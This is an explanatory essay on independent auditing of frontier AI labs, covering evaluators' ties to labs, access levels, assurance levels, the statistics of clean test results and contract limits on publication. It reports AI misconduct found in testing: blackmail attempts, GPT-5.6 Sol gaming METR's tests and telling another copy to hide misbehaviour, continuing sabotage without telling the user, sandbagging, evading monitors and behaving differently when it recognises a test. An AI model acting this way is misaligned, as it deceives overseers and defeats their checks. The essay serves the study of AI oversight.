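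Observers can also think a model is more dangerous than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) reported on a critique by Britain's AI Security Institute of tests for scheming. The institute compared some of this research to work in the 1970s, when scientists excited by the prospect of talking to apes read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. It complained of missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers let models read a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some models tried blackmail, and headlines treated this almost as a discovery about their character. Most of the coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the other options one by one. The researchers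 reasonably defend such tests as a way to find out what a model is capable of, but that doesn't establish how it will usually behave.

Fear of losing friends' good opinion may do little to restrain a company. Suppose that breaking a promise to an evaluator would bring a lab $1 billion in earlier sales, and that fifty of its employees have friends at the evaluator. If each would give up $1 million to avoid the embarrassment, which is a generous estimate, the total is $50 million, or 5% of what the company would gain. Those employees may not even take part in the decision. Exclusion is also a weak deterrent, because an executive whom evaluators shun still has thousands of colleagues to talk to. The prospect of future dealings, which keeps the climbers careful, matters less to a lab that expects to pull decisively ahead of everyone else.

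Disapproval does have some force when it comes from people the company needs. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. The departures may not have caused his change of course, but skilled researchers are scarce, so a lab can't ignore many resignations. That penalty depends on staff being willing to leave, so an evaluator can't impose it.

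The last premise is false for AI. The climbers take care partly because each of them will be on the rope. Hugging Face had no part in designing or running OpenAI's test, but it suffered the break-in. Members of the public are even further removed, since they don't hear the gossip and can't exclude anyone from a circle they don't belong to.

In laboratory studies, people with a generally prosocial outlook favoured their own group only when doing so did not harm outsiders, while more individualistic people favoured it regardless. This is mildly encouraging about prosocial people, but they have to see the harm to avoid it, which is difficult when the people at risk are strangers and the harm is uncertain.

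The argument thus supports a narrower conclusion than it reaches. Knowing the people is a good reason to believe they can do the job and mean what they say today, but predicting whether their organisation will keep to that next year requires other evidence.

### Do labs and evaluators know each other too well?

People in the AI safety field have argued publicly about whether evaluators are independent of the labs. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues that independence depends on structure rather than personal honesty. In its account, evaluators who share the labs' culture will have the same biases and test for the same failures. Those with friends at the labs will feel a need to make their findings look reasonable to those friends, and those who may want a lab job later can hurt their careers by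 criticizing the labs.

According to the essay, all three problems exist at METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. The essay also reports that the British institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and that the head of safety at the American government's equivalent had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive.

Several readers thought that citing the shared house went too far. One pointed out that the arrangement was nine years old and asked for evidence that it had affected anyone's work. Another called the argument guilt by association and compared AI to finance, where regulators hire from Wall Street because few other people understand the business. That reader had lived with people they disagreed with, was willing to disagree with them publicly, and thought critics should judge evaluators by their decisions. The adviser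 replied that people who choose to live together are more likely to think alike, so living together is evidence, though not proof. In the adviser's view, journalists and the public have to use such evidence because companies hide so much of the better evidence.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Who an official once lived with is weak evidence about that official's judgement. But if most evaluators in a field have worked, lived or trained with the people they evaluate, that is much stronger evidence that the evaluators as a group will overlook what the labs overlook. One reader made nearly this point, suggesting that a competent evaluation firm with no connection to the labs' social circle would be very valuable. The comparison with finance explains why the overlap exists but doesn't address the shared blind spots.

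The circle includes funders. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety work. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical account published in 2026, found no evidence that his job had directly influenced the funder's grants, but it criticizes the lack of any safeguard against such influence. The same account describes SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but has also lowered its score more than once. Neither fact settles whether the tie affects the ratings, since Anthropic may be the best of the companies and still deserve lower marks.

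David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, El Destape reported. METR refuses payment from frontier labs and donations from their employees, and Barnes sold her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest. These steps address financial ties but can't do much about friendships, which perhaps nobody should want METR's staff to give up.

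The best evidence that good relations affect an evaluator's work comes from METR. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this shaped the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It let companies drop out silently, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell how much these choices came from personal warmth and how much from the need for future access, and METR's staff may not be able to either.

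By contrast, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the evidence in the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, automating research and development. It had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

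METR eventually agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields. So the review shows that people with many ties to a lab can publish criticism that embarrasses it. It is weaker evidence that they would publish a finding that would stop a launch.

Organisations can at least write rules about personal ties, as they do about money. Open Philanthropy says its staff's close connections with the groups it funds provide useful context but also create conflicts of interest. Staff who investigate grants must list any relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and former employers who overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. Depending on the strength of the tie, the investigator may have to tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. Under *Our Norms on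 Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research removes people from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company, but the published summary of these norms does not mention friends or partners. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it has been unable to mitigate.

Open Philanthropy's approach seems the better model for evaluators, but it would be hard to apply in a field this small. METR's website now lists Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's member of the Hugging Face investigation, among its technical staff. An evaluator that excluded everyone with a friend at the lab it was evaluating might have nobody left to do the work.

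### Distrusting a rival for being a rival

The habits that make people too trusting of friends can also make them too suspicious of competitors. In the experiment by Kugler and colleagues, the groups' extra suspicion was unwarranted and costly. The experimenter tripled the money that senders handed over, so each dollar a sender held back reduced the two sides' combined total by two dollars.

A sense of mission may make this worse. The charity supporters in Zurich treated outsiders worse than they treated people whose loyalties they didn't know. Fehrler and Kosfeld suggest this could make trust very low between, say, an environmental charity and an industrial company. Safety researchers who joined a lab because they thought its competitors were reckless could easily do the same. They might dismiss a competitor's warning as marketing, or assume its safety team is less serious because of where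 it works.

When a lab is deciding whether to trust a rival, it is useful to ask whether their interests coincide on the matter at hand. Suppose a rival warns a lab that a widely used monitoring tool misses a certain kind of sabotage. Both companies want their monitoring to work. Checking the warning would waste 1 unit of the lab's staff time if the warning were false and save 20 if it were true. By Coleman's formula, the lab should check if it thinks the warning has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being true, or about 5%, so it should check even if it expects its rival to be wrong or lying nine times out of ten.

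A lab has reason to doubt a rival's warning if acting on it would help the rival. For example, the rival might say that a training method is too dangerous to use but quietly go on using it. This doubt comes from the rival's interests, so it would apply equally if the two safety teams were old friends.

### What is left of the case for social ties

The strongest argument for close ties is that evaluators need to understand what they are evaluating. Labs' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, says that METR therefore has to keep up with the latest safety research, which means hiring people who might otherwise work at a lab. An evaluator with no ties to the lab would probably share fewer of its blind spots but have more of its own.

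The defence of trust within a group mostly holds for competence, because colleagues are best placed to judge it. A recommendation from someone who has worked with an evaluator for years should raise a lab's confidence in the evaluator's tests, but it should add much less to anyone's confidence that the evaluator would publish bad news about the recommender. A sensible compromise is to let insiders do the technical work and have someone from outside the group, perhaps an auditor from aviation or medicine, question their conclusions. The outsider would miss some technical points but wouldn't have to worry about disappointing friends.

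Existing ties also speed up the work. A member of Anthropic's staff started a joint exercise with METR to test the company's defences. The exercise was separate from the work for the Frontier Risk Report, but METR later used some of the findings there. METR also thanked staff at all four participating companies for helping to develop a process that had no template. People who already trust each other can begin before lawyers have anticipated every problem. This speed matters because a model may be out of date within months, and it does little harm as long as the terms are settled before the evaluator has findings to report.

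Perhaps the most important benefit is that an employee who sees something alarming may tell a friend outside the company before telling a stranger or a regulator. But the employer can prevent this. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside assessment and was finalising contracts with assessors.

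The public can't yet judge who is right about the dismissals, but employees may now hesitate to call a friend at an evaluator, and many options like this were never open to those who had no friend there. Anthropic has tried to make such conversations part of the job. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it encourages its staff to share information with the METR team in its offices as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. A junior engineer who knows nobody at METR can then raise a problem with the team without guessing whether the company allows it.

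## How much an audit can show at each level of access

An employee can tell an evaluator where to look, but what the evaluator can establish depends on the access the developer gives it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access. With grey-box access, an evaluator can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or can fine-tune the model on data the evaluator chooses. The paper treats time and background information as separate parts of access.

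### Testing from the outside

Black-box access can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. If an evaluator asks for a program that breaks into a computer and the program works, the evaluator doesn't need to see the weights. Showing that a model can't do it is much harder, because nobody can try every prompt, and a failure may only mean that the evaluator asked badly or stopped too soon. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget, so the tests showed only the minimum the model could do.

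Scores can also be too high. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could do software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

Raw chains of thought make such tricks easier to spot. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a test in which the British institute placed GPT-5.6 Sol in research tasks where sabotage had already begun. The model continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not tell the user, so an evaluator who read only the model's messages would have missed most cases.

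Auditors can rely on this kind of evidence only as long as models reason openly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

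If a model refuses to tell an evaluator how to make a pathogen, the evaluator learns little about what the model knows. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could get by defeating them, but not how hard that would be. To find that out, an evaluator has to attack the protected product. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the British institute the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that checks for dangerous requests, and live feedback on what its filters had flagged. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking (single methods that work on many forbidden requests), often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those methods, but the institute expects to find similar ones. Ordinary attackers don't get such feedback and would probably need longer.

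### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It reports that OpenAI let it query the final model and a "railfree" version, and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR does not list the model's weights or internal activity among the things it received.

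METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others, it packed its early submissions with code that would reveal the hidden tests used for marking. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

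| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding loopholes, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than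 five years of full-time work, is too high to be useful.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the independent test contributed less to it than a reader might assume from the term "independent evaluation". METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions.

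METR focused more on what the model could do than on its intentions. It was somewhat reassured that the cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI caught this, it would probably catch something worse. The next month's attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument, since OpenAI had early warnings but did not understand them. An evaluator can't discover that kind of failure from a list of incidents the company chose to share.

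METR also explained why better behaviour in future models might worry it more. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model seemed much better behaved, further training might have made it honest or better at escaping the monitors. METR called the question of which had happened "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because answering it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

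### Models that recognise tests

A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave well in the test and differently afterwards. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

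A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. The best evidence on whether models do so comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through its tasks. When they removed passages in which it considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment covered only one model, but because the researchers changed its reasoning directly, the results are better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

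A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose weights anyone can download, and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed. The pattern may partly reflect the difference in style between exam questions and casual chat, but the results are still a reason not to conclude that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention it.

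The same problem makes one result for GPT-5.6 Sol hard to interpret. Apollo found that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model may be worse at recognising tests or better at not mentioning them. More black-box testing would not show which explanation is correct.

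Apollo declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, objects that this was treated as a procedural footnote. The objection seems fair because, although Apollo was right to decline, a safety test that can't produce a result is a finding about the limits of what anyone knows about the model.

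One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations that users had with an older model and has the new model write the replies, which gives it fewer clues that it is being tested. An outside evaluator can't do the same without access to those conversations.

### Looking inside the model

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) argues that evaluators must now assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. Reading the chain of thought helps only with awareness that the model puts into words. Apollo argues that evaluators also need white-box access to the model's internal activity, which gives a signal that is harder to suppress through training. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5% and spoken awareness at 0.8%.

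Apollo asks for access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal activity as it runs. It also wants evaluators to be able to steer the model by changing this activity. Anthropic has steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by damping the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, so that the models act more as if the situation were real. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased.

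Apollo's most persuasive demand is that outsiders who check a developer's conclusion should get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used to reach it, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. The developer has already built the tools, so it can hardly say that they are impractical, though it may still worry about security.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this access helps. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities in certain tests, a practice known as sandbagging. A second team, which did not know how the first had trained them, had to find the sandbaggers. It misjudged most of the models when it could only question them and examine their internal activity, and it still misjudged most of them when it could also train them. Sandbaggers that imitated a weaker model looked genuinely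 weak. The first team had also given harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious and set off false alarms in the tools that read internal activity.

The second team restored a sandbagging model's full performance on a test by fine-tuning it on just one correct answer to a test question. Some honest models improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Fine-tuning is especially valuable to an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because that evaluator may not need such proof. The first team had built in the sandbagging artificially, so real sandbagging might be harder to undo.

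### The company's records and staff

An auditor who understood one model perfectly would still know little about the company that runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. An auditor may examine the public product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe alone may be unsafe together, and a company may guard its product well but its weights poorly. The Hugging Face attack shows the danger of examining only the public product. OpenAI had built the main model involved for internal research, so even a fully accurate audit of ChatGPT could have missed it.

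Internal records and interviews let an auditor look for these errors. Release records can show whether managers followed company policy, and alert logs can show how long someone took to respond. The people who do the work can explain what the documents leave out, such as the fact that nobody on the team responsible for alerts works weekends.

Incident records can also change a conclusion that test results seemed to support. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

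An auditor also needs documents to check a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim provides little reassurance unless the second is true. Running the same assessment again would not test the second claim, because a model that had fooled it once could fool it again. A reviewer has to know how Anthropic conducted the assessment and what it would have missed.

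The company writes the records itself, so they can't include incidents that nobody noticed, and a dishonest company can leave out others.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and time and has to make fewer assumptions.

| Level | What it requires | What it can detect | What the auditor still assumes |
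|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with chains of thought and safeguards switched on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access; full safety arguments, sample logs and incident information; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
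| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

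In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. It set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and projected that it would be feasible by mid-2026. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates were uncertain and depended on heavy investment starting soon.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AAL-1. The auditors whom companies must hire under the White House accord will need something like AAL-2, because they must check whether internal controls operate as intended. An AAL-1 audit cannot detect when people don't do what the documents describe.

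The levels are useful shorthand, but they combine access, information and time, which may not go together. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a great many internal records, which gave them some of the access of a high level, but they had only six days, less than the lowest level usually requires. A report should therefore state its access, information and time separately, as Charnock and colleagues do, even if it also gives a level.

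Many organisations back the proposal, but fewer of them are independent than it may seem. Staff of METR and Apollo are among the paper's many contributors, and Apollo wrote its case for white-box access with AVERI, which Brundage belongs to.

### What a clean result is worth

The depth of a test matters because a model can pass a shallow test and still have a serious flaw. Suppose 1,000 models are awaiting release and 200 of them have a serious flaw. A test that catches half of the flawed models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones will pass 100 flawed models and 760 sound ones. A model that passes therefore still has an 11.6% chance of a serious flaw (100 out of 860), down from 20% before the test.

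In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the test, s is the share of flaws that the test catches and f is the rate of false alarms, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(flaw | clean result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the test catches 90% of flawed models instead of half, only 20 flawed models pass along with the 760 sound ones, and the chance that a passing model is flawed falls to 2.6%.

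An alarm from a weak test is more informative than a pass. The test that catches half of flaws raises 140 alarms, of which 100 are correct, so an alarm increases the chance of a flaw from 20% to 71%. A developer can therefore reasonably act on an alarm from a short black-box test but should not take much comfort from a pass.

Evaluation awareness makes a pass even weaker evidence. If flawed models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only 10% of them. It would then pass 180 flawed models, and a model that passed would still have a 19.1% chance of being flawed, barely lower than before the test.

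A developer might run a second test to make up for a weak first one. Suppose the second test also catches half of flawed models, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It will catch 50 of the 100 flawed models that passed the first test. That leaves 50 flawed models and 722 sound ones that passed both, so the chance that a passing model is flawed drops from 11.6% to 6.5%.

But if the second test misses the same flaws and makes the same false alarms, it will pass the same 860 models, and the chance will stay at 11.6%. Most pairs of tests probably fall somewhere in between. If the second test caught only 20 of the 100 flaws that the first had missed, the chance would be about 10%. For evaluators who learned the subject from the same people, 10% may be closer to the truth than 6.5%. A developer that already has two such reports might learn more from someone who reads its alert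 logs than from a third team with similar prompts.

### Is deeper access worth the cost?

Deeper access takes up engineers' time and exposes secrets, so a developer may reasonably ask what it would get in return. The best evidence that the answer may be "little" comes from *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. They then gave an AI investigator different tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour, which is roughly the quantity s in the calculation above.

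With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. White-box tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone, because noisy information about a model's internal activity can distract an investigator from better leads.

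This is a good reason not to assume that auditors with more access will find more, but a weaker reason to refuse them access. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may need less help to use their tools well. None of the 14 hidden behaviours involved acting well only during tests, the case that worries Apollo most. If a developer's public service doesn't let people bypass the usual chat format, auditors also need the developer's cooperation to use the best black-box tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so an auditor who suspects a well-hidden flaw has more reason to ask how the company trained the model.

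Deeper access is more likely to be worth its cost when a missed flaw would do more harm. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Moving from the cheapest AAL-1 audit to the cheapest AAL-2 audit would add about $700,000. Suppose again that 20% of models have a serious flaw, and that releasing one would cost the company and everyone else $100 million in total. Each extra percentage point of flaws caught would then save $200,000 per audit on average, so the AAL-2 audit would cover its extra cost if it caught 3.5 percentage points more of them.

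If a missed flaw would cost only $10 million, the better audit would have to be 35 percentage points more likely to catch it, and AuditBench gives little reason to expect white-box tools to achieve that. The calculation also assumes that the developer would stop a release after an alarm, and it leaves out delays and leaks. The objection is therefore strong for a minor update to a fairly harmless model, for which Charnock and colleagues also think black-box access may be enough, but weak for a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself.

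Much of the useful access is also easier to provide than the term "white-box" implies. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and still show an evaluator the model's raw reasoning, offer a version without safeguards, and allow fine-tuning. It can also let the evaluator spend an afternoon with the people who read the alerts.

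## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with good access may still be unable to publish what it finds. METR urged caution about its own work on GPT-5.6 Sol partly because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the contracts that give it this power. An outside assessor must submit any research publication to OpenAI for written approval. The contract's terms and anything the assessor discovers by using an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its review to those grounds.

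Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes. Redaction is narrower and removes only specific confidential details. An auditor subject to neither can still depend on the developer for income, future invitations or its list of questions.

### Five kinds of dependence

People usually notice an auditor's financial ties first. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as payment or as free use of its models, and some decline it. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, but refuses work where the pay depends on the result and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. METR relies on donations, including money from Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

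A flat fee removes the incentive to reach a particular conclusion on the current job, but the auditor may still want to be hired again, so it matters who chooses the auditor. If developers can pick from several, an auditor may win business through a reputation for leniency without anyone offering a bribe. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

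Other income from a client may compromise an auditor more than the audit fee does. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. A consulting firm that evaluates a lab could face the same temptation if it also sold the lab other services.

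Whoever sets an audit's scope decides which questions the auditor answers. The auditor can answer them all honestly and still leave out the one the public most needs answered. The party that controls publication decides how much of the findings anyone else sees.

The last kind of dependence is the need to maintain a relationship with the labs, which affects even evaluators who take no fee. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state Assembly, has heard similar things from evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying so that they will be invited back.

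Nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes depend on developers in different ways:

| | Nonprofit | Commercial firm | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors and governments; developers may supply free use of models | Usually the developer | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer, unless anyone can download the model | The developer | The government, but developers can refuse where testing is voluntary |
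| Who sets the scope | The two sides, by negotiation | The two sides, by contract | The government, within the access it gets |
| Who controls publication | Depends on the agreement; the developer can often redact | Depends on the contract | The government, which may keep findings secret |
| Why the auditor needs the relationship | Access | Access and income | Access, unless the law guarantees it |

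Government institutes are the most financially independent of AI developers, and some have security clearances that private testers lack. But a government may want its own AI industry to win, or may prefer to keep an embarrassing finding quiet. The types of auditor also overlap, since METR, a private tester, takes some government money.

Having other work also helps an auditor stay independent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote on the forum LessWrong that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. An organisation that mainly tests unreleased models has more to lose if developers cut ties.

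### A report that no company could veto

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows how much access a nonprofit can get by negotiation. Four labs shared internal models, raw chains of thought and other non-public information for the report. METR wrote a private report for each lab. Each lab then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

None of the four companies had the right to approve that report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits to correct errors or add information. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to stop. These findings were unflattering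 to the companies, and under METR's earlier arrangements a company might have been able to block the report.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that some interesting details supporting its key claims were removed without a note. Each company could withdraw without any public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part for a while and then left.

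Silent withdrawals and softened findings mislead readers in different ways. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a test caught 100 of the 200 flawed ones and passed 860 models, of which 11.6% were flawed. If evaluators softened 40 of those 100 correct findings until the reports read as clean, there would be 900 clean reports, and 140 of them (15.6%) would cover flawed models. Every clean report would then be weaker evidence that a model is sound.

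If the developers of those 40 models withdraw instead, the chance that a model with a clean report has a flaw stays at 11.6%. But the public sees 100 alarms in 960 reports (10.4%) instead of the 140 in 1,000 (14%) that the evaluators raised, so the industry looks safer than it is. A public list of every assessment that begins would largely solve this, because a missing report would then warn the public of a possible problem. The list would burden only developers who wanted to withdraw.

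Softened findings are harder to detect. METR admits leaving out weak claims that were unflattering to the companies. A careful editor would have cut them too, so the omissions are harmless if METR held flattering claims to the same standard. If it did not, the omissions made the companies look better than the evidence did. One reader of METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is a good reason to expect any bias to favour the company.

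### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked under tighter terms. On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question is reasonable, though the answer might shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

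The agreement left out other questions on METR's list, including whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to fix the problem. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication and could not check its claims. Their own report is therefore a much better guide to what the agents did than to how well OpenAI handled the incident.

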